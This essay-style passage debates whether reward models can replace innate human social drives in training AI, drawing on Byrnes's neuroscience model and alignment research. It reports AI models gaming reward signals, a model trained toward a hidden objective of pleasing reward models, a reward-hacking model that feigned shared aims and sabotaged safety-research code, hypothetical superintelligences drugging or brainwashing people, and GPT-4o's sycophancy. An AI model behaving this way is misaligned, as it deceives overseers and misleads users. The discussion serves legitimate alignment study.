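A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* asked why such exploitation isn't a much bigger problem in the brain. The reader compared the brain to a *generative adversarial network*, in which one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Training makes progress only while the two are fairly evenly matched. The learning subsystem has roughly nine times the volume of the steering subsystem, whose design also has to fit in the genome, so the reader would have expected the cortex to find strange ways of triggering reward without help from technology.

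Byrnes asked what it would look like if the brainstem failed to supervise something much smarter than itself. He objected to treating the two subsystems as rival agents, since neither has goals of its own. He wrote that if we did say the steering subsystem "wants" people to eat under certain conditions, then people defeat it whenever they take the appetite-reducing drug Ozempic. He mentioned caffeine, melatonin and the stimulant Adderall as similar cases.

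The reader agreed that neither subsystem is an agent but pointed out that producing these drugs took many people working together. The need for such cooperation may explain much of the brain's apparent robustness. The reader gave the example of an inborn spider detector, which works well because spiders don't adapt to it. A toy spider hung over someone's bed can fool it, but such pranks are rare. For most of human history, almost everything that tasted sweet was food. One person's cortex has a single lifetime to find exceptions, whereas a chemical industry can search for them systematically.

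The reader also suggested that the steering subsystem borrows some of the cortex's ability. In Byrnes's model, it does this through Thought Assessors, so the supervisor's information improves as the learner learns. Comparing the sizes of the two subsystems therefore underestimates the brain's supervisor. Kenton and colleagues similarly used the learner's ability to help the supervisor when they trained the policy to criticize its own solutions for the judge.

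It's also harder to say what counts as exploitation in the brain, because there is no gold score. Someone on a diet who drinks sweetened water is doing what they set out to do, even though they are cheating a detector by the standard of what helped our ancestors survive. Sympathy is a clearer case. If a friend's grief is painful to think about, visiting might help, but staying away and thinking about something else also stops the pain. This exploit needs no technology, and most people have probably used it, so the steering subsystem has not made people reliably kind even at their present level of ability.

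### Why most people don't pursue reward directly

If the cortex simply tried to get as much reward as possible, heroin would be an obvious choice. Most adults know roughly what heroin does, yet they don't try it. In Byrnes's model, this is because the valence of the thought "I'll try heroin" depends on what the Thought Assessors have learned about the concepts in it, such as addiction and losing one's family. Until the person takes a first dose, the large reward from the drug can't correct the Thought Assessors, so it has no effect on their forecast.

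Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general version of this point in his 2022 post "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target". He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so it shapes a learner without necessarily becoming something the learner seeks. InstructGPT's training, for example, used the reward model's score only to update the policy, which never received the score as an input. This process doesn't require the policy to have a concept of reward or to want it.

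Pope takes a similar view. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that developers trained GPT-4 by minimizing prediction error, but that this isn't GPT-4's goal. Elsewhere, he said that humans like ice cream because they ate it and their reward circuits responded. His lesson for AI was to avoid rewarding bad actions. One critic asked whether this just meant using the correct reward function. Pope had already conceded that it would be hard, because developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards.

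Turner's argument therefore doesn't rule out overoptimization. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained did not need to have a high score as their goal to overoptimize the reward model. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses that contain apologies, ordinary updates will make the policy apologize more.

Herd thinks Turner's claim is true of some systems but not of the ones that matter most for safety. He takes it to be about *model-free* algorithms such as PPO, which strengthen actions that led to reward. A *model-based* learner predicts the outcomes of several actions and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. People do this at least some of the time, particularly for important decisions, and Herd thinks they do seek reward, though badly.

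One objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which would give a person a simulated life of wonderful experiences. Most people say they would refuse to enter it. Herd replies that people estimate future reward by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging them, so the painful thought of leaving their family behind outweighs years of pleasure. He expects more rational and capable people to pursue reward more accurately, and he expects the same of AI systems that plan.

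Another participant doubted this, because many very capable people give up pleasure for things they value, even when they fully understand the choice. The participant argued that even if intelligence makes people slightly more likely to seek reward, that doesn't make reward the goal of human thought, just as classical music wouldn't be the goal of musical taste if intelligent people liked it slightly more. A person can also adopt a life goal for emotional reasons and then care about it for its own sake.

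Herd admitted that his answer rests on theory and that he didn't know how to test it on people. His explanation of the experience machine also fits almost any choice, since he can always say that some vivid loss lowered the expected reward. Byrnes's account requires fewer assumptions. He holds that a plan's appeal depends on the valence that experience has attached to its parts, which may or may not include pleasure.

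The disagreement matters for premise 4. A learner that reward has only shaped will exploit the flaws in its supervisor that it came across in training, while one that seeks reward will also look for new flaws and find more of them the more capable it is.

### Models that learn about their own scoring

In 2025, Anthropic researchers created a language model that aimed to please reward models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit.

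This is hard to explain if training can only strengthen particular habits. The model had learned something closer to "do what reward models like" and applied this to new cases. That is consistent with Turner's argument, since reward can shape a learner into one that seeks reward. But the researchers produced the objective on purpose, so the study shows that a language model can have such an aim, not that ordinary training usually creates it.

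In a second Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other settings, in ways that the training had not directly rewarded. For example, it pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged code for safety research.

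When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. Training rewarded the same kind of act in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the act meant in context. This fits Turner's view better than Herd's. If the model were only seeking reward, there would be little reason to expect permission to cheat to make it more trustworthy elsewhere.

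Byrnes had worried about this kind of training in *Foom & Doom 2*. He suggested that rewarding success makes a model more competent but also makes scheming more common. Developers might reduce the amount of scheming that comes with a given gain in competence, but perhaps never to zero. The effect of giving permission is evidence that they can reduce it a good deal, though the cheating itself remains.

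A model's behavior alone may not settle the disagreement between Turner and Herd. Suppose an agent taking a test tried to find out how the scorer worked. This would look like Herd's prediction, because the agent would be treating the scoring as something to investigate. But a student who asks how an essay will be marked may care only about the grade, or may want to know what the question means. Training that often rewarded attention to the scoring could also produce the behavior as a habit, as Turner would expect. In either case, the agent would be looking for information about its supervisor, and Gao and colleagues' curves do not cover learners that can do this.

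Premise 4 is therefore false for a reward model that stays fixed while its learner improves. Better graders, fresh comparisons and critics can delay the point where a higher score stops meaning a better answer, but nobody has shown that they can delay it indefinitely. The brain has the same weakness, but a baby knows nothing about its hypothalamus. By the time people learn that reward circuits exist, they have already spent years learning to value other things. A language model can learn about reward models, their biases and how to exploit them before it receives its first score.

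## Whether a reward model can replace innate social drives

Premises 3 and 4 are false as stated, and premise 2 holds in only one sense, but the conclusion could still be true. A reward model might serve the same function as an innate social drive in a way the analogy with the brain doesn't capture. To judge that, we need an account of what innate social drives do for people. Byrnes offers one, though parts of it are speculative.

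### How inborn circuits could respond to a friend's feelings

Suppose your friend Zoe is unhappy. Your steering subsystem has no concept of Zoe and no detector for her mood. In the 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a circuit that could still respond to her.

The mechanism behind social drives starts with inborn detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. Any of these can turn on a signal that means roughly "I'm thinking of another person". Thought Assessors learn to predict this signal, so thinking about someone in another city can also turn it on.

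The circuit then needs a reading of Zoe's feelings. The cortex has learned concepts for bodily feelings, which signals from your own body normally keep tied to how you feel. Byrnes proposes that when the person signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. The feeling concepts then settle on whatever fits the rest of the thought, which is about Zoe. An assessor that learned to recognize displeasure from your own experience now detects hers. Learning pauses during that moment, so the mismatch with your own body doesn't train the response away.

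Two more quantities determine the reward. One is how far you regard the person as a friend or an enemy. The other is physiological arousal, which rises when an encounter seems important. In simplified form,

$$\text{reward} = f \times a \times p$$

where $p$ is how pleased the other person seems, $f$ is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and $a$ is arousal. Suppose your boss and your neighbor both count as friends, with $f$ at 1, but $a$ is 3 for your boss and 1 for your neighbor. If each looks displeased, with $p$ at −2, your boss's displeasure gives a reward of −6 and your neighbor's gives −2. The same displeasure in an enemy, with $f$ at −1 and $a$ at 1, gives +2.

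Nothing in this circuit checks what the other person is thinking about. But it responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. Many of its rewards therefore arrive when someone feels good about you in particular, and you come to want that too. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the rewards into four kinds:

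| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

One circuit may produce both sympathy and the wish for approval, yet some people have much more of one than the other. Byrnes suggests that this depends on what sets the circuit off. Someone who hardly reacts to a face across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would get most of her social rewards from approval, so she would mainly learn to want approval.

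Byrnes says he is less confident in the more specific parts of the proposal. Nobody has found the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. He cites experiments in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they were friendly toward. He grants that a simpler rule, such as a reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak, could explain this kind of help.

Evolutionary psychology offers some independent support for distinguishing concern for one's standing from concern for others. *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (Sznycer, 2019) treats pride and shame as adaptations that manage how much other people value us, and guilt as a way to make up for giving too little weight to the welfare of someone who matters to us. This doesn't show that one circuit produces both kinds of concern.

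### What each drive produces alone

Suppose a friend is miserable about a dissertation she badly wants to finish. Sympathy Reward favors whatever ends the misery, which could include talking her out of the degree or slipping an antidepressant into her coffee. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that a superintelligent AI with only this motive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.

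Sympathy Reward also gives people a reason to avoid feeling sympathy. Besides looking away, they can start to see the sufferer as an enemy (which makes $f$ negative in the formula), as unimportant (which reduces $a$) or as not quite a person (which turns off the person signal). Byrnes thinks this is part of how people come to dehumanize one another.

Approval Reward alone would make someone want to be liked, however that came about. Such a person would claim credit, dodge blame and tell people what they wanted to hear. A superintelligent AI with the same motive might brainwash people into adoring it.

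Approval Reward can make people behave well even when nobody is watching. Imagining a friend's admiration gives a small reward, and Byrnes guesses that many people think about how others see them around 10,000 times a day. Over the years, this becomes pride in being a certain sort of person. The sort depends largely on whom they admire, so the same drive can make one person proud of being honest and another proud of being ruthless.

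In Byrnes's account, people avoid forcing happiness on others mostly because of Approval Reward, which makes them proud of respecting other people's wishes. Sympathy Reward gives them a reason to care how others feel even when nobody will praise them for it. He argues that Sympathy Reward would do nothing at one extreme of strength and override everything else at the other, so some range in between must let it matter without taking over. But nobody knows where that range is, and a mind within it wouldn't necessarily be kind.

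A replacement for these drives would therefore have to make a system care how people fare and also make it respect what they want.

### Knowing what is kind without caring

Byrnes bases his claim that people need innate social drives partly on people who understand ethics but aren't moved by it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines someone with no social drives who sees a man named Ahmed standing in line. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people in the line get some, but this makes the observer want to join only if he already likes ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's mind doesn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also use their understanding of those they are about to kill. Byrnes adds that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others have only taught them to fake empathy better.

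He suspects that the root cause of sociopathy is chronically low arousal. In the formula, a small $a$ weakens both sympathy and the wish for approval. Hunger and most other drives don't depend on $a$ in this way, so they keep their normal strength. Such a person would know what others consider wrong, but would pursue his own interests as usual and not be much troubled by anyone's distress.

Byrnes divides people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder into two groups, one with something like an anger disorder and one with low arousal, and his explanation fits only the second. Psychologists who study empathy also distinguish feeling another person's distress from being concerned about it, and people can feel it without being concerned.

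One reader of Byrnes's posts reported almost no guilt or concern for others, but a very strong wish to be liked. A partner's suffering occasionally made the reader feel awful, but this rarely led to a wish to help and sometimes turned into anger. Low arousal can't explain this, because it would have weakened the wish to be liked as well. Byrnes suggested that the reader might have the missing feelings without noticing them, or might have learned long ago to avoid sympathy because it hurt too much. This is a single self-report, and his explanations are guesses, but it suggests that knowledge, shared distress, concern and the wish for approval can occur in different combinations.

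Evidence of this kind also concerns the learner more than the supervisor. A reward model only has to make judgments such as which of two condolence letters is kinder, and a person with no compassion could do that. The policy has to behave kindly, but pretraining turns its predictions directly into behavior, so the gap Byrnes describes between knowing and wanting doesn't automatically appear.

### An adult's sense of humor

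Byrnes's main objection to the conclusion is that a reward model approximates the preferences of human adults, which are related to innate drives but very different from them.

His example is laughter. He expects the innate drive behind it to involve certain hormone levels and poorly studied signaling pathways in the hypothalamus. An adult's sense of humor includes puns, irony and jokes about office politics. A reward model trained on people's choices between jokes would learn something about their sense of humor but almost nothing about those pathways. Similarly, a reward model that scores considerate answers higher has learned what adults regard as considerate, but it has nothing like the circuit that made them care.

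Byrnes is right that a reward model copies adult preferences rather than the innate drives behind them, but those preferences might be good enough, or even better. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code, and nobody knows what those lines are, whereas anyone can collect comparisons to train a reward model. A working copy of the drives would also need something like a human childhood to turn them into adult values. Adult preferences already include the results of that process.

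Adult judgment also corrects some of the drives' mistakes. Inborn detectors for faces and voices can lead someone to worry about a teddy bear or ignore a person whose face is hidden. Most adults know that the teddy bear doesn't matter, and a reward model can learn this from them. Developers can also leave out the wish to dominate. Byrnes warns against copying human instincts exactly, because those instincts include bloodlust and status-seeking and because an AI won't grow up in a human body and culture.

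Innate social drives keep producing new preferences, whereas a fixed reward model can only extrapolate from its training data. When comedians invent a new kind of joke, for example, people's existing brain circuits let them discover that they like it. A reward model may score the joke accurately if it closely resembles jokes in the training data, but may fail if the joke is really new. The reward model may have the same problem with kindness in situations that no rater has seen.

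A less obvious problem is that many of the raters' preferences are about how they want others to treat them. A completely selfish person who was panicking about a presentation would still prefer the warm answer to the blunt one. In principle, developers could train a reward model on the choices of selfish people and get one that scores warm answers higher. Written instructions can help by telling raters to consider people other than the user, but the reward model still learns something closer to how people like to be treated than to a desire to treat others well.

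Byrnes describes his point as narrow. He says he might even agree that reward models capture adult preferences well, and he would find much of Pope and Belrose's optimism plausible if future AI were trained the way language models are now. He wants people to defend that claim directly, without appealing to innate drives.

### Whether many reward functions would work

Pope and Belrose emphasize that innate human drives are simple compared with a large trained network. Byrnes agrees, but doesn't see how this helps while nobody knows what the drives are.

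A commenter on the debate suggested why a reward model might be able to replace innate social drives. If a few simple rules, together with a culture, are enough to produce human values, then the rules probably don't need to be exactly right. Evolution found them without foresight, so many other rules might also work. The commenter added that judging is usually easier than doing. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and reward models are often small and easy to train compared with the systems they supervise.

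Byrnes answered with his AlphaZero example, in which reversing a very simple reward produces a player that tries to lose. The commenter thought this change was unrepresentative and expected brains to be robust to smaller ones.

A rule can be short and still be one of very few that work, just as a six-digit code is short but may be the only one in a million that opens a safe. Evolution found suitable drives, but over a very long search. Squirrels presumably have drives about as simple as ours without ending up with our values. If Byrnes's theory is right, even a small change can matter a lot, because turning down one multiplier, arousal, could be enough to make a sociopath.

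The point about judging supports reward models in general better than it supports this conclusion. A child who knows she is hungry is judging her own comfort, which is easier than judging whether an answer serves someone else's interests.

Another commenter doubted that people need a special drive for niceness, since being nice usually brings good results. Someone who grows up in a small town may learn both to quote the Bible and to be nice, because people there respond well to both. In a big city, quoting the Bible stops working but being nice still works, so the person's niceness becomes more general. Byrnes objects that even if cooperation is in someone's interest in 95 percent of situations, they won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5 percent, at least if they can tell which is which.

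USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, reports an experiment in which participants came to care more about someone whose joy had been paired with rewards for the participants. The effect was subtle, but it lasted after the rewards stopped. Byrnes holds that the brain unlearns a desire once it fails to predict reward, so the persistence is slight evidence against his view. But the participants presumably already had social drives, which could have sustained the new attachment. The study can't show how the same rewards would affect a learner without such drives.

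### Kindness that was already in the text

Perhaps pretraining on human text already teaches the language model kindness, and the reward model only has to select it. That would make the conclusion more plausible.

Byrnes accepts much of this for current language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he writes that systems trained to imitate people aren't ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate aren't. When people in novels or online forums are nice, they usually aren't planning to betray anyone.

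*Foom & Doom 2* divides a pretrained model's behavior into three parts. Some of it is nice and would stay nice if circumstances changed. A smaller part is nice but would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose. The rest is incoherent, grumpy or otherwise unwanted. Byrnes draws them as slices of a pie chart without giving figures, but the reweighting formula from RLHF shows how the argument works.

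Suppose the slices start at 45, 5 and 50 percent. Training gives a reward of 3 to anything that looks nice and 0 to the rest, with $\beta = 1$. Later training rewards success on difficult tasks. Suppose that behavior from the second slice earns 1 point more in this later training, because it includes a willingness to lie and cheat.

| Stage | Nice and stays nice | Nice until it pays to betray | Incoherent or grumpy | Ratio of first to second |
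|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 45% | 5% | 50% | 9 to 1 |
| After rewards for niceness | 85.7% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 9 to 1 |
| After rewards for success | 73.7% | 22.3% | 4.1% | 3.3 to 1 |

Rewarding niceness nearly eliminates the third slice and would make the model much more pleasant for users. But the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of niceness, so it multiplies both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The favorable ratio came from the text, and rewards for success then make it less favorable.

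This picture is simplified, because a real policy isn't a mixture of three fixed characters. The ratio between the two kinds of niceness stays constant only if both earn the same reward on every training prompt. If a model that would betray people in a crisis also cuts corners in small ways, a good reward model could favor the kind that wouldn't, at least a little. Reweighting fixed characters also wouldn't explain why Anthropic's cheating model did less harm elsewhere once it had permission to cheat.

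The evidence for the last row is also mixed. Byrnes relies partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models. Some of this behavior came from faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating, and developers can fix those tasks.

A reward model can't replace innate social drives, because it only raises the share of considerate behavior in a policy that already produces it. Innate social drives turn a newborn with no concern for anyone into an adult who has some. If the same reward model trained a system that had never learned from human text, there would be no considerate behavior to reinforce. Byrnes expects such a system to pursue even a harmless-sounding goal like "it's good if the human is happy" ruthlessly, for example by forcibly drugging the human.

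A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that human-like goals might survive even if training relied much more on reinforcement learning. People invent things by trying to achieve results, and their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might inherit both the inventiveness and the restraint.

Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but don't learn the process that takes him from one to the other. He thinks that adding such a process, as in his sealed-box example, would bring the ruthlessness back. The reader wasn't convinced that it must, but thought developers would probably create ruthless systems by accident. Nobody has yet built the kind of system they were arguing about, so neither view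 has been tested.

### When users reward flattery

*Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. It can be mistaken for kindness. We would expect it in a system that has a drive for approval but no concern for people.

Byrnes imagines an AI that gets its reward when a supervisor named Hugh approves of what it has done. Hugh will approve of some dishonest actions as well as honest ones, so the AI learns to come across well to Hugh rather than to be the kind of AI he would approve of if he knew everything. Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty, because people react immediately to how someone comes across. He wrote this about brain-like AGI, but something similar had already happened to a language model.

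On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals that measure, for example, correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

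A small change in how two reward signals are weighted can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while the signal from users' ratings scores them 0 and 3. If the ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 1.6 to 1.4. At 30 percent, the flattering answer wins by the same margin.

The tests before release relied on some of the same preferences. When OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, they seemed to like it. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in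 part, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is the company's own early assessment. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so we can't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The assessment also doesn't show that the model wanted approval, since higher scores for flattery would have been enough to produce the flattery.

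The case shows the weakness of training a reward model on how people rate the answers they receive, since a kind friend sometimes says things that people would rate poorly. Many users liked the answers, so even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have had the same fault.

Innate drives don't prevent flattery either. Sympathy Reward responds to how happy the other person seems, and a compliment makes most people look happy. Approval Reward makes us want them to like us. Byrnes thinks this is partly why powerful people end up surrounded by flatterers, and says he has felt the same pull when talking to famous people he admires.

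Byrnes thinks a person can become reliably honest by a different route. Someone who hates being confused will tend to admire people who explain things clearly. Approval Reward then makes that person proud of doing the same, even when listeners would rather hear something else. Byrnes would like to build this into brain-like AGI, but he isn't sure how the mechanism works and admits it sounds convoluted.

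Developers of language models can reward honesty more directly, because they can score it separately from whether the user is pleased. For example, a rubric can include an item for telling a panicking speaker that the opening of the talk is confusing. That item has to carry enough weight that the honest response scores higher than the compliment the speaker would rather hear.
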